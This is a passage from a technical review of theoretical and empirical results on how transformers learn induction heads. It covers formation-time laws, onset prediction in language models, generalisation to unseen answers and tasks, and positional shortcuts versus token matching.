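dα/dt ≈ β · dβ/dt

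The output weight γ can grow before attention has learned anything. At that stage, the second layer returns the average of the 2n items and answers in the context. One of these is the right answer, so outputting this average beats outputting zero by a margin of order 1/n.

The match strength β can't grow until γ does, just as the key-query matrix couldn't grow until the output matrix did in the one-layer calculation. Two factors of 1/n also slow β's growth. An untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly, so the last answer holds only a 1/(2n − 1) share of its item. Attending slightly more to that position, one of 2n, then adds another factor of order 1/n to the change in the output.

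The link α cannot grow until β has grown, because carrying the item to its answer has no effect until the second layer matches on that item, so the equation for α has an extra factor of β. Solving the three equations gives the following times, measured in steps multiplied by learning rate.

| Parameter | Reaches ½ after about | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, output | 0.7n | 70 |
| β, match | n² | 10,000 |
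| α, link from answer to item | 1.7n² | 17,000 |

Muşat and colleagues prove the order in which the three numbers grow, and that the time this takes scales as n for γ and as n² for α and β. They define the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed ½, but it doesn't yet work well at that point. At n = 100 with α = ½ and β = 1, the right answer still gets less than 1% of the query's attention. The equations imply α ≈ β²/2, so β grows at a rate proportional to e^(β²/2). Growth therefore accelerates, and both α and β rise sharply after a time of about 2.5n². The time to a working head is thus also quadratic in n, and the improvement is sudden even though the equations are continuous.

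In simulations of the three-parameter model, the emergence times followed the predicted quadratic curve. α and β counted as having emerged once they reached 0.1, a threshold chosen to show the gap between them more clearly. The order of emergence also agrees with Bietti and colleagues' experiments.

### What tips the model off the plateau

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, study Markov chains over V = 10 states, their term for tokens. They also describe four phases of training on a limited set of chains, but their formation-time theory assumes a new random chain for every sequence. Since relabelling the states leaves the data unchanged, each content-matching block of the key-query matrices reduces to a single number, much as in the rotation argument.

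The simplified model mixes four predictions, with weights that add up to one. One prediction repeats the last state, and the other three come from the two attention layers. At the start, attention is uniform and those three all predict the overall frequencies of the states in the sequence. Repeating the last state is a poor guess for these chains, so its weight quickly falls to zero. The loss then plateaus for a long time before dropping sharply to the level of a statistical induction head.

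Two attention parameters cause the drop in loss: δ, the first layer's preference for the immediately preceding position, and β, the match strength. In a rough calculation, the loss on the plateau depends on them only through the product βδ. The starting point would then be a saddle, where the loss falls if both parameters become positive or if both become negative, and nothing would steer training towards the induction head. Gibson and colleagues show that this calculation omits two small terms that do steer training towards it.

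The term for δ arises because random chains have a slight tendency to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. This makes the state before the current one a slightly better guess for the next state than its overall frequency suggests. Attending to the previous position therefore improves the first layer's direct prediction, which has no role in the finished induction head. This increases δ at a rate of about F/(3n), where F ≈ 0.08 for the paper's chains.

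The term for β comes from the untrained first layer. If a state often follows the current one, then positions holding that state often come right after the current state, and the first layer's average at those positions contains slightly too much of the current state. The excess at position i is of order 1/i, which adds up to about log n over the sequence. β therefore rises at a rate of about I · log n/(3n), where I is a constant that depends on the distribution of chains. A short inequality shows that the quantity corresponding to I for a single chain is never negative.

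The induction head begins to grow from the start of the plateau, without needing a chance fluctuation. The loss hardly moves at first because a softmax barely responds to scores well below 1. Once β and δ are both around 1, the softmax's exponentials dominate and the loss drops sharply, which Gibson and colleagues describe as a cliff.

They tested the theory by redrawing the second-to-last state after generating each sequence, which removes the tendency that drives δ. The theory then predicts that β still grows in proportion to time, while δ grows only through its coupling to β, in proportion to time squared. Simulations of the simplified model matched both predictions.

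β grows faster than δ, so it determines when the head forms, which is after a time proportional to n/log n. If the model trains on predictions at every position instead of only the last, the many short contexts speed this up, and the time becomes proportional to 2n/(log n)². The n/log n rule also held in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer, trained with plain gradient descent with momentum. The theory does not fully capture training with more elaborate optimisers or position encodings.

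### Why one theory gives n² and the other n/log n

Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the formation time by 4 under the quadratic law and by about 1.8 under n/log n. In both models, an untrained first layer carries a small amount of information about the item to its answer, and this makes β grow. The laws differ because the models make different assumptions about the data and the loss.

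The logarithm comes from the position of the match. Muşat and colleagues always query the last pair, where the trace is weakest, at 1/(2n − 1). In a Markov chain, matches occur throughout the sequence, and the early ones have a much stronger trace, so the average over positions is of order (log n)/n. Querying a random pair in the item-answer task would make β grow faster by a factor of roughly log n.

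The remaining factor of n has two causes, and removing either would eliminate it. The first cause is that the right answer occupies only one position in the item-answer task, so its share of the average shrinks as 1/n. With ten states, the current state recurs about n/10 times, so the share of useful positions stays constant. The second cause is that squared error depends on the absolute change in the output, which is tiny. Gibson and colleagues use cross-entropy on a prediction that is a weighted average of the states in the context, so their loss depends on the relative change in the right answer's probability. If the item-answer model used this loss and treated the attention on the right answer as its probability, β would grow at a rate of about 1/(2n) and the whole process would take time proportional to n.

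Position encoding also affects learning speed. Gibson and colleagues' δ is shared by all positions, so every position contributes to learning it. Nichani and colleagues give every pair of positions its own score, and by their gradient formula the score from a late position to its parent initially grows at a rate of order 1/n². The quadratic law is therefore a result about one combination of task and loss, and need not hold for induction heads in general.

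### Longer patterns

A token may depend on several earlier tokens, called its parents, as in an n-gram model, where the parents are the previous few tokens. For k parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a solution with k first-layer heads. Each head copies one parent, and the second layer attends to positions where all k match. Training reached this solution in experiments, but only from random starting weights, because heads that start out identical receive identical gradients and never specialise. The paper leaves open a proof that training reaches this solution, which would require explaining how the heads come to copy different parents.

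Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on random Markov chains with two to eight symbols. The models first predicted all symbols equally, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and then the frequencies of pairs. On chains with longer dependencies, they went on to use the frequencies of longer sequences. The single-symbol stage is the plateau in Gibson and colleagues' theory. Edelman and colleagues' proof covers two gradient steps of a simplified linear model on two-state chains. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Siyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to several heads and a feed-forward layer. Muşat and colleagues cite it as further support for the view that the layers learn in stages.

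### Predicting the onset in language models

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear early in the training of language models, during a short window when the loss drops visibly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the training set-up alone predicts when this happens. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. To detect the heads, they fed the models random sequences repeated twice and measured how much attention went to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

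With B sequences per batch and n tokens per sequence, the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is about

U ≈ 573,000/(B^0.37 · n^0.62)

For B = 16 and n = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed onsets in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

Doubling the context length brings the onset forward by about a third in updates, whereas both theories predict a delay. The most likely reason is that the proofs use the population loss, whose gradient is an exact average, so a longer context can't reduce noise. In real training, a longer context or a larger batch means more tokens per update, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this causes the earlier onset. Measured in tokens instead of updates, each doubling of the context delays the onset by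 about 30%. The optimiser may also contribute. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients slow learning less.

Natural text also becomes more repetitive as the context grows. To separate this effect, Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages containing a repeated token pair while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition did not significantly change when induction heads began to form, but they then formed faster and ended up stronger. No heads formed when only 30% of passages contained repeats, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. In further tests on artificial text, whether heads appeared depended largely on how often pairs recur and how reliably the same token follows when they do. Chan and colleagues had found that clustered repetition favours in-context learning. Muşat and colleagues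 suggest this may be because clustering places an item close to its earlier occurrence, which may act like a shorter context, but they have not tested this.

### Training without a reward for copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that the burst of induction-head formation marks the start of a wide range of in-context abilities. If so, a theory of when these heads form would cover much more than copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposal by training two one-billion-parameter language models on the same text. One model's loss left out every token that completes a pair already seen in the context, since an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from that model's loss.

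At the end of training, the altered model's copying accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. Losing a third of the training signal does not explain this, because a control model that had lost the same number of tokens at random did almost as well as the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model reached 93.7%, the control 93.5% and the altered model 13.3%.

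Both models were then tested on 34 tasks whose answers have to come from stored knowledge or skill, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the altered one. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right answer often appears among the examples and a model can score by copying it. When examples with the right answer were excluded, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the altered model's rose to 22.1%. In this version of the test, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training.

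The sudden drop in loss also came mostly from copying. A common measure of in-context learning is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. This measure jumped early in the ordinary model's training but not in the altered model's. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only where copying could not have supplied either token, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump either. The abrupt transition in the theories of Muşat, Gibson and their colleagues thus corresponds to the onset of copying in language models, and we can infer little from it about when the other abilities arrive.

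The experiment weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so a small amount of matching may still have helped. A stricter version also left out the loss on near-copies, such as the same word with and without a leading space, and removed 52.5% of the tokens. With the answers excluded from the examples, the model trained this way still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. The main comparison used one training run per model, though two supplementary runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Accuracy was also low throughout, with neither model getting more than about 6% right on word translation.

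## What is proved about answers and tasks absent from training

A head that matches and copies can return an answer without having stored it, so it should work on answers that were absent from training. Proofs establish whether trained models do this only for some meanings of "unseen", a word that covers at least four situations. Training might consist, for example, of lists such as "Mira violin, Tomas cello, Ines flute, Tomas".

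- A new sequence is a list that did not occur in training, although its names, instruments and pairings all did.
- A new pairing combines a name and an instrument that both occurred in training, but never together.
- A new answer is a word that never served as an answer in training. It may have occurred elsewhere, as "cello" does in "the cello case is heavy".
- A new task is a new rule for producing answers. In the theorems about tasks, all the answers in a context come from one hidden rule, such as a linear function, and the model has to apply that rule to the query.

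Results about the population loss cover new sequences because that loss averages over every sequence the distribution can produce. Muşat and colleagues' results likewise cover new pairings and new answers, because they draw fresh random vectors for every sequence. But a language model has a fixed vocabulary, and some of its tokens may never have been the right answer in training. Chan and colleagues' retrieval test uses new items but familiar labels, so it does not cover this case.

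When the training set is finite, even accuracy on new sequences has to be proved. Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, treat a context as a probability distribution over tokens, which lets it be arbitrarily long. Each context mixes several distributions, and the query refers to one of them. The model has to recall that distribution and predict from it. Kawata and Suzuki prove that the error of a shallow transformer with learned softmax attention shrinks, as training data grows, at the fastest rate any method could guarantee. The proof assumes that the input densities satisfy a particular regularity condition. It applies to the weights that fit the training data best and does not establish whether gradient descent finds them.

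### A guarantee for new answers

The most direct theorem about new answers is by Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang. Their task has a set of trigger tokens and a separate set of answer tokens. Each sequence has one trigger q and one answer y, drawn at random from the two sets. The sequence ends with q, and the model must produce y. The trigger q also appears at least once earlier, and every earlier q is followed by y. No other trigger appears. The rest of the sequence can follow any distribution, whereas most proofs in this area need it to be random.

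In this set-up, a sequence never contains two competing pairs, so a model could solve the task by attending to whatever follows any trigger, without checking that the trigger equals the query. The theorem is therefore more about copying what follows a known trigger than about choosing the right pair among many.

The model is the one-layer transformer described earlier, in which training adjusts only the strengths λ_q in a key-query matrix of fixed form, and the query q gives the score λ_q to every position right after q and 0 to all others. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also fix the value matrix at the identity, set the feed-forward layer to zero, and make the output layer read off token embeddings. They use linear attention, in which the raw score serves as the weight, with no softmax. If the pair occurs C times, the logit of y is Cλ_q, all other logits are 0, and the probability of the right answer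 is

P(y) = e^(Cλ_q) / (e^(Cλ_q) + V − 1)

Training starts from λ_q = 0 and uses normalised gradient descent, which rescales each gradient to length one before multiplying it by the learning rate η. With a single trigger, each step adds exactly η to the strength, so λ_q = ηt after t steps, regardless of the filler. The loss is then at most (V − 1)e^(−ηt). Each step multiplies this bound by e^(−η), which is called a linear rate. Without normalisation, the gradient would shrink along with the loss, and for C = 1 the loss would fall only like 1/(ηt).

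Now replace y throughout a test sequence with a token that was never an answer or a trigger in training. The attention weights depend only on the preceding token, so they stay as they were, and the new token gets the logit that y would have had. Since C is at least 1, the model gives the new answer a probability of at least

e^(ηt) / (e^(ηt) + V − 1)

For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and one trigger, the formula gives these probabilities.

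| ηt | Pair occurs once in the context | Pair occurs twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |

With η = 0.1, ηt reaches 6.9 after 69 steps. For k triggers, the paper gives three different strengths. The convergence theorem has ηt/k, its proof derives ηt/√k, and the bound on new answers uses ηt. The proof's value follows from the update rule, because a step of length η shared equally among k strengths moves each one by η/√k. With five triggers, the new answer would therefore reach probability one half at ηt ≈ 15 instead of 6.9. Equal sharing also requires the triggers to be statistically alike, an assumption that isn't needed for one trigger.

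### How much the weight pattern supplies

The trained model has one adjustable number per trigger, and no setting of these numbers could make it treat one answer differently from another. The imposed form therefore guarantees, before training begins, that the model generalises to new answers, and training only determines how confident it is. The same reasoning covers new pairings. The model does not generalise to new triggers, because it has no number for a token outside the trigger set. When such a token appears as the query, all the logits are zero and the model guesses uniformly. A key-query matrix proportional to the identity, as in the numerical example with match strength β, would have handled new triggers too.

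Without the imposed form, gradient descent can settle on a key-query matrix whose cosine with the ideal one is about 0.58, as mentioned earlier. In the proof, the trigger q has two possible answers, y₁ and y₂, and the same filler word w always stands just before the final trigger. Gradient descent then moves the matrix along a single direction,

(E(q) + Ẽ(w)) (E(y₁) + E(y₂) + 2Ẽ(q))ᵀ

whereas the ideal matrix is E(q)Ẽ(q)ᵀ. The extra terms record accidents of the training data, namely that w comes before the query and that the answer is always y₁ or y₂. The derivation omits the gradient that pushes down the scores of filler words, so the true limit may not be exactly 0.58. The conclusion survives this, because every gradient step contains the factor E(q) + Ẽ(w), and that factor alone keeps the cosine at or below 1/√2, about 0.71.

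A matrix can be poorly aligned with the ideal one and still retrieve new answers. If the learned matrix pointed exactly in the direction above, scores would be proportional to 6 for a familiar answer after the trigger, 4 for a new answer after the trigger, and 2 for a familiar answer elsewhere in the sequence. The new answer would still score highest in a sequence with no familiar answers. So the theorem proves that gradient descent learns irrelevant regularities, but the evidence that this harms generalisation comes from experiments.

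To test answers absent from training, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang compared 13 versions of the one-layer model, using 60 words, contexts of 256 tokens, five triggers and four answers. The six versions with the imposed weight pattern did as well on new answers as on familiar ones. The seven with at least one freely trained matrix failed on new answers, although five of them reached zero loss on familiar answers. In one of those five, only the key-query matrix was trained freely, and the other matrices were fixed in their ideal form. When all the matrices were trained freely, the loss on new answers grew as training continued.

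Two of the six successes mean little, because the model could not give the right answer a high probability, whether that answer was familiar or new. Both used softmax attention, whose weights add up to one. With the value matrix fixed at the identity, this keeps the right answer's logit at 1 or below, which limits its probability to about 4% in a vocabulary of 60 words.

The free models probably failed because of the training data. The 51 words that were neither triggers nor answers served as filler, so the model had seen the "new" answers many times, but never as the correct prediction. Lowering the logits of all filler words reduces the training loss, and so does raising those of the four answers. A model with free weights can do both and come to rely on a short list of permitted answers. Such a list would be of little use in Bietti and colleagues' task, where a trigger's answer can be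 any of the characters. A larger set of training answers would presumably weaken the shortcut, but the theorem gives no threshold. It proves that a one-layer transformer can represent a solution that extends to new answers and can tune it quickly, but not that gradient descent finds that solution.

### Adding a generic token

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also study a version of Chen and colleagues' task, in which a generic token τ replaces the answer with probability α. They analyse the fully trained model, for one trigger and any α between 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step.

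They again choose the form of the weights, this time as

W_KQ = λ(E(q)Ẽ(q)ᵀ − E(q)E(τ)ᵀ)

F = E(τ)(γE(q)ᵀ + Ẽ(q)ᵀ)

where F is the feed-forward matrix. The attention score of a position that follows the trigger is λ, but if that position holds τ, the second term cancels it. Attention therefore collects only real answers and gives y the logit Cλ. The feed-forward layer works on the last position's vector plus what attention has collected, and gives τ the logit Cλ + γ. All other logits are zero. As λ grows, y and τ take all the probability between them, and the choice γ = ln(α/(1 − α)) divides it in the correct proportion, α for τ and 1 − α for y. No model can do better, because the choice between the two is random. For α = 0.2, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.50.

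Since α is unknown in practice, the training procedure estimates it by counting how many of the M training sequences end in τ. This fixes γ, and normalised gradient descent then trains λ alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population loss exceeds the best achievable value by no more than

b/(min(α, 1 − α) − √b) + (V − 1)e^(−ηt), with b = ln(2/δ)/(2M)

For α = 0.2, 2,048 training sequences and 95% confidence, the first term is about 0.005. The second term goes to zero as training continues. A new answer again behaves like a familiar one, and its probability approaches 1 − α.

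A further theorem shows that once ηt exceeds roughly |ln((1 − α)/α)|, or 1.4 for α = 0.2, the feed-forward layer's largest logit is always τ and the attention layer's largest is always y. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues observed, but most of it follows from the imposed form, in which F can only write to τ and the key-query matrix ignores τ. The theorem confirms that this division of labour is optimal, and Chen and colleagues' argument about noise gives a reason why gradient descent would arrive at it.

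In finite-data experiments, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained three versions of the model on 2,048 noisy sequences. All three did well on new sequences with familiar answers. On new answers, the version with the full weight pattern generalised perfectly, the one with a free key-query matrix generalised partly, and the one with no imposed pattern failed. Good performance on held-out sequences therefore does not show that a model will generalise to new answers.

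### New tasks that reduce to new pairings

Theorems about new tasks are older than those about new answers, and several of them concern retrieval. *In-context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang) studies a one-layer transformer with softmax attention that learns linear functions in context. The items are orthogonal vectors from a fixed set, and each sequence has its own linear function, which determines each item's answer. According to *In-Context Learning with Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the context must be much longer than the number of items in the set, so that the query's item almost certainly appears in it. The trained head then concentrates its attention on copies of the query and returns their answers.

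When the items are orthogonal, requiring the answers to be a linear function of the items doesn't constrain them, because some linear function produces any list of answers. A new task in this setting is a new set of pairings between known items and numbers. Unlike Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's proof, this one follows gradient descent on softmax attention, so the matching arises in training.

In *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for classification by a transformer with softmax attention and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. Each item is the sum of a relevant pattern and a smaller random amount of an irrelevant one, and all the patterns are orthogonal. A task picks two relevant patterns and labels one +1 and the other −1. Items with any other relevant pattern have random labels. With six relevant patterns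 there are 30 possible tasks.

Training does not need to include all 30 tasks. The theorem requires only that the training tasks label each pattern +1 as often as −1. Six tasks arranged in a cycle meet this condition: pattern 1 against 2, 2 against 3, and so on, ending with 6 against 1. The model reaches a small error on all 30 tasks after a number of training steps that grows slightly faster than the number of patterns. The context must contain enough examples with the query's pattern, so the required context length grows in inverse proportion to the fraction of examples that have it.

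The trained attention layer puts almost all its weight on examples that have the same relevant pattern as the query, and the feed-forward layer extracts their labels. If a new task pairs pattern 1 with pattern 4, the model has already learned to match on both patterns, and the context supplies the labels. The model learns in training which directions of the input to match on, but it does not have to learn matching itself, because Li and colleagues start the query and key matrices as small multiples of the identity. Attention therefore gives slightly more weight to similar items before the first training step, much as it does with the small starting strength β₀ in Nichani and colleagues' proof.

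The theorem of Li and colleagues also covers new relevant patterns that are linear combinations of the old ones, provided that the coefficients sum to at least 1 and the new patterns are orthogonal and have the same length as the old ones. For example, the condition on the sum allows (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2, whose coefficients sum to about 1.41, but excludes (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2, whose coefficients sum to 0. The sum probably matters because it determines how much a new pattern overlaps with the average of all the relevant patterns, and the important neurons in the feed-forward layer respond to that average as well as to the label. In a three-layer GPT-2 model trained on such data, the error stayed below 1% when the sum was at least 1 and rose when it was smaller, so the condition seems to matter beyond the one-layer model in the proof.

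*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) quantifies the effect of a more general change in the inputs. When test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs, the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor grows by an amount proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

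### When the context does not contain the query's item

All the results so far require the query's item, or its pattern, to be in the context. Yang and colleagues study the case where it isn't. They use K items, each with m hidden features. Each task is a vector w of weights on those features, and the answer for an item with features f is w · f plus noise. The context gives the answers for n of the items, and the model must predict the answers for all K.

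Suppose item C's features are twice those of item A minus those of item B. Without noise, C's answer is 2y_A − y_B whatever the task, so a model that has learned the coefficients 2 and −1 can compute it in every task. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a one-layer transformer with several softmax heads learns such coefficients for every item, and that its loss approaches the minimum at a linear rate. The task vector affects the prediction only through the answers in the context, and the prediction is linear in those answers, so the guarantee extends to any task vector of bounded size, even one the training distribution could not have produced.

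One head is enough for retrieval, but not here. Softmax weights are positive, so a single head gives every answer in the context a coefficient of the same sign, while the example needs one positive and one negative coefficient. The convergence guarantee from random starting weights requires at least n heads, but it does not require orthogonal items or long contexts.

When the answers are noisy, or the context has too few examples to determine w, the trained model behaves like ridge regression, which looks for a w that fits the answers and penalises large values. The ideal penalty depends on the noise level. The model learns a penalty m/n times as large, where m is the number of features and n is the number of examples in the context. It therefore shrinks w too much when there are fewer examples than features, and fits noise when there are more. In an experiment with 100 features and contexts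 of 50 to 150 examples, predictions were closest to the best possible when n was near 100.

Yang and colleagues call this generalisation to unseen examples, but the items are unseen only in that the context does not show their answers. The same n items appear in every context, and the training loss includes all K items. The model also has separate output weights for each item, so it cannot handle an item from outside the set. The solution is partly memorisation, because the weights store the coefficients that connect C to A and B. The model memorises how the items are related and takes the task from the context. It handles new tasks easily for much the same reason that Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's model handles new answers easily, because in both cases the weights never had to depend on the thing that changes.

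### Recalling by label and continuing a sequence

Each of these models produces a single output, but answers in real use often run over several tokens. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models start and continue such answers using the same ability. They used series of five-component vectors. Within a series, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. They cut several series into segments, shuffled the segments together, and marked each with a label identifying its series. They chose the labels at random for each sequence, so the model could not memorise them. When a label reappears, its series resumes where it stopped.

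To predict the first vector after a repeated label, the model has to use the label to find the earlier series and apply that series' matrix to its last vector. To predict the second vector, it can ignore the label, because the data has no noise and the first vector is enough to identify the series it continues. Both methods require the hidden matrix, which the model can only learn from the context.

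Daniels and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model with 2.4 million parameters on mixtures of 40,000 series, and tested it on series that were not in training. Each test sequence contained ten vectors from each of up to 19 series, then the label of one of those series, then its next ten vectors. The model learned to continue a resumed series long before it learned to use the label to predict the first resumed vector. Tests on sequences unlike the training data suggested that its predictions from the second resumed vector onwards depended little on the labels. The researchers then removed connections in the network to find the smallest part that could still make each prediction, and the parts for the first and second resumed vectors were completely distinct.

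So the model uses at least two mechanisms, and the theorems about matching describe only the one that starts the answer. Both mechanisms worked on new series, but they appeared at different times in training. A score averaged over all the tokens of an answer could rise steadily while the model still could not recall by label.

Daniels and colleagues looked for the same gap in OLMo, a language model with public training checkpoints, by giving it translation examples in the prompt. The model again learned to produce the second token of an answer well before the first. This evidence is weaker than that from the synthetic series, because the first token of a translated word is often enough to predict the second, so a model could complete the word without using the examples.

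## When the model learns positions instead of matching tokens

In Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's experiments, models with freely trained weights failed on new answers because the training data allowed an easier rule than retrieval. Position can also provide an easier rule. In Kawata and colleagues' task, the two gaps of random tokens both have length ℓ in training, so going to the halfway point works as well as matching the trigger. The halfway rule fails when the gaps differ in length. Kawata and colleagues study which rule the first gradient steps favour and how that depends on the variety of gaps in the training data.

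### One step learns both rules

P(t) denotes the marker of position t, and E and Ẽ denote the embeddings of the current and previous tokens. As in the earlier calculation for one trigger, a first step on the value matrix links each token to itself as an answer, and a second step on the key-query matrix raises the scores of positions that hold the answer. Here two positions hold the answer, ℓ + 2 as the current token and ℓ + 3 as the previous token.

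The answers change from sequence to sequence, so their embeddings average out of the second step. The position markers and the trigger w remain. For a single gap and a single trigger, the step gives, to leading order,

W_KQ ∝ (1/T) (P(ℓ + 2) + P(ℓ + 3) + Ẽ(w)) (P(T) + E(w))ᵀ

where T = 2ℓ + 3 is the position of the second trigger. The factor 1/T comes from the uniform attention at the start, and it means that longer sequences contribute less to the step.

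Multiplying out the brackets gives four kinds of link. Suppose gap ℓ occurs with probability q_ℓ and there are k equally likely triggers. For a query at position T, the links have these average strengths.

| Part of the query | Positions whose score it raises | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Its position T | The halfway position and the next one | q_ℓ/T, for the one gap ℓ that fits T |
| Its token w | The position after the earlier w | (1/k) Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3) |
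| Its token w | Each answer position used in training | (1/k) q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3), for each gap ℓ |
| Its position T | The position after any trigger | (1/k) q_ℓ/T, for the one gap ℓ that fits T |

The first row is the positional shortcut and the second is the matching operation of an induction head. Each gap puts the second trigger at a different position, so each gap has its own shortcut link. Varying the gaps therefore divides the positional signal among many links, while all the gaps add to the same matching link. Having more triggers does the opposite, because each trigger has its own matching link but all triggers share the positional ones.

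If gaps are spread evenly from 10 to 19 and the test sequence has its second trigger at position 23 (a gap of 10), the positional link has strength 0.0043 and the matching link has strength 0.032/k, where k is the number of triggers. The matching link is about seven times stronger with one trigger, about equal with seven, and weaker with ten.

### The max-sum ratio

Since 2ℓ + 3 is roughly proportional to ℓ, the strongest positional link exceeds the matching link by a factor of about kR, where

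R = max_ℓ(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

Kawata and colleagues call R the max-sum ratio. It equals 1 when all training sequences have the same gap, and it is at least 0.1 when there are ten different gaps.

| Gaps in the training data | Max-sum ratio R |
|---|---|
| One gap only | 1 |
| 1 to 10, equally likely | 0.34 |
| 10 to 19, equally likely | 0.14 |
| 100 to 109, equally likely | 0.10 |
| 1 to 10, with probability proportional to the gap | 0.10 |

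The second and third rows both have ten equally likely gaps, yet their ratios differ by a factor of more than two. When the gaps are short, the shortest one dominates the sum because short sequences get larger gradients. Among gaps of 100 or more, the differences in length hardly matter.

### What the theorems guarantee

With unlimited data, if R is below c₁/k for some constant c₁, the trained model gives the right answer on every sequence that fits in its context, whatever the two gaps are. If R is above c₂/k for some larger constant c₂, it fails on some sequences. The proof constructs one by filling both gaps with copies of a single token u and moving the first trigger away from its usual place. The model attends to the halfway point, where the token is u, and outputs u.

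The positional rule and the matching rule both fit every training sequence, so even unlimited data from the same source would not reveal the error. Varied gaps lead to matching only because they change which rule the first training steps strengthen more.

The theorem leaves a wide middle range open, because the constants in its proof work out to about 0.06 for c₁ and 6.5 for c₂ when k is large. With these constants, the failure result applies only to tasks with more than about 40 triggers. The proof also assumes that k is much smaller than the cube root of the vocabulary size V and that contexts are much shorter than V/k². The guarantee covers new gaps but not new triggers, because each matching link belongs to one trigger from training.

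A second theorem gives the same transition for finite data. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the numbers of sequences needed for the two steps are

M_KQ ≈ (V³/k²) (Σ_ℓ √q_ℓ)²

M_V ≈ (V⁵/k²) (Σ_ℓ √q_ℓ / Σ_ℓ(q_ℓ/ℓ))²

When all gaps are equally likely, (Σ√q_ℓ)² equals the number of possible gaps, so having more of them favours matching but also raises the amount of data required. The bounds are loose. For 16 tokens, two triggers and gaps from 3 to 8, the second formula gives about 38 million sequences, but 8,192 were enough for the matching link to dominate in Kawata and colleagues' experiment with these settings.

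### Long gaps help but cost more

Suppose the threshold is exactly 1/k and there are ten triggers. If the gaps are equally likely and start at 1, they must run to 12,367 to bring R down to 0.1, because the sum of 1/ℓ grows only logarithmically. If they start at 10, they need to run only to 26.

The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues look for the distribution of gaps that meets the threshold with the lowest average ℓ². The best distribution uses only gaps from 1 to k, each with probability proportional to its length, which makes q_ℓ/ℓ the same for all of them.

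| Gaps, for ten triggers | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12,367, equally likely | 51 million |
| 10 to 26, equally likely | 348 |
| 1 to 10, with probability proportional to the gap | 55 |

This optimum accounts for compute per sequence but not for how many sequences training needs. The last distribution also does better than the middle one on the number of sequences, since the gap-dependent part of the formula for M_V is about 280 for the last row and 4,700 for the middle one. However, the theorems assume gaps of at least 4, so they do not strictly cover a distribution that includes gaps of 1, 2 and 3.

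### Experiments, including ordinary training

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model with the two-step procedure on equally likely gaps, trying many ranges between 3 and 15. In the test sequences, the second trigger stayed at a position seen in training and the first moved. Accuracy generally rose as the longest gap increased, and with more triggers the model needed a wider range of gaps to succeed.

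The model made two predicted kinds of error. Sometimes it output the token at the halfway point. At other times it output the token at the answer position for the shortest training gap, wherever the second trigger was. This second error occurs because the trigger token itself becomes linked to familiar answer positions, most strongly to the earliest (third row of the table of links). Both errors became rarer as the longest gap increased.

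They then trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and separate query and key matrices, updating all weights together with AdamW, a standard optimiser. This model did not receive the previous token in its input, so it also had to learn that step. The task had 32 tokens and a single trigger, with gaps of up to 40. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both positional errors, although the transition was less sharp. Training stopped once accuracy on familiar data passed 90%, so the experiment does not show whether a model that first learns the shortcut would later stop using it.

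### When more data is enough

In Kawata and colleagues' task, the shortcut is a perfect rule for the training data. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, study a case where position gives only part of the answer. Their target is itself an attention layer, which mixes the tokens of a sentence x using the weights

(1 − ω) softmax(x q* q*ᵀ xᵀ/d) + ωA

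Here q* is a fixed vector of d numbers, so the first term depends on the content of the tokens. A is a fixed table that depends only on their positions, and ω sets the balance between content and position. The model is one attention layer with a single trainable vector q, and its input includes fixed position markers. This attention compares tokens along one direction instead of testing whether they are equal, so it is simpler than retrieval.

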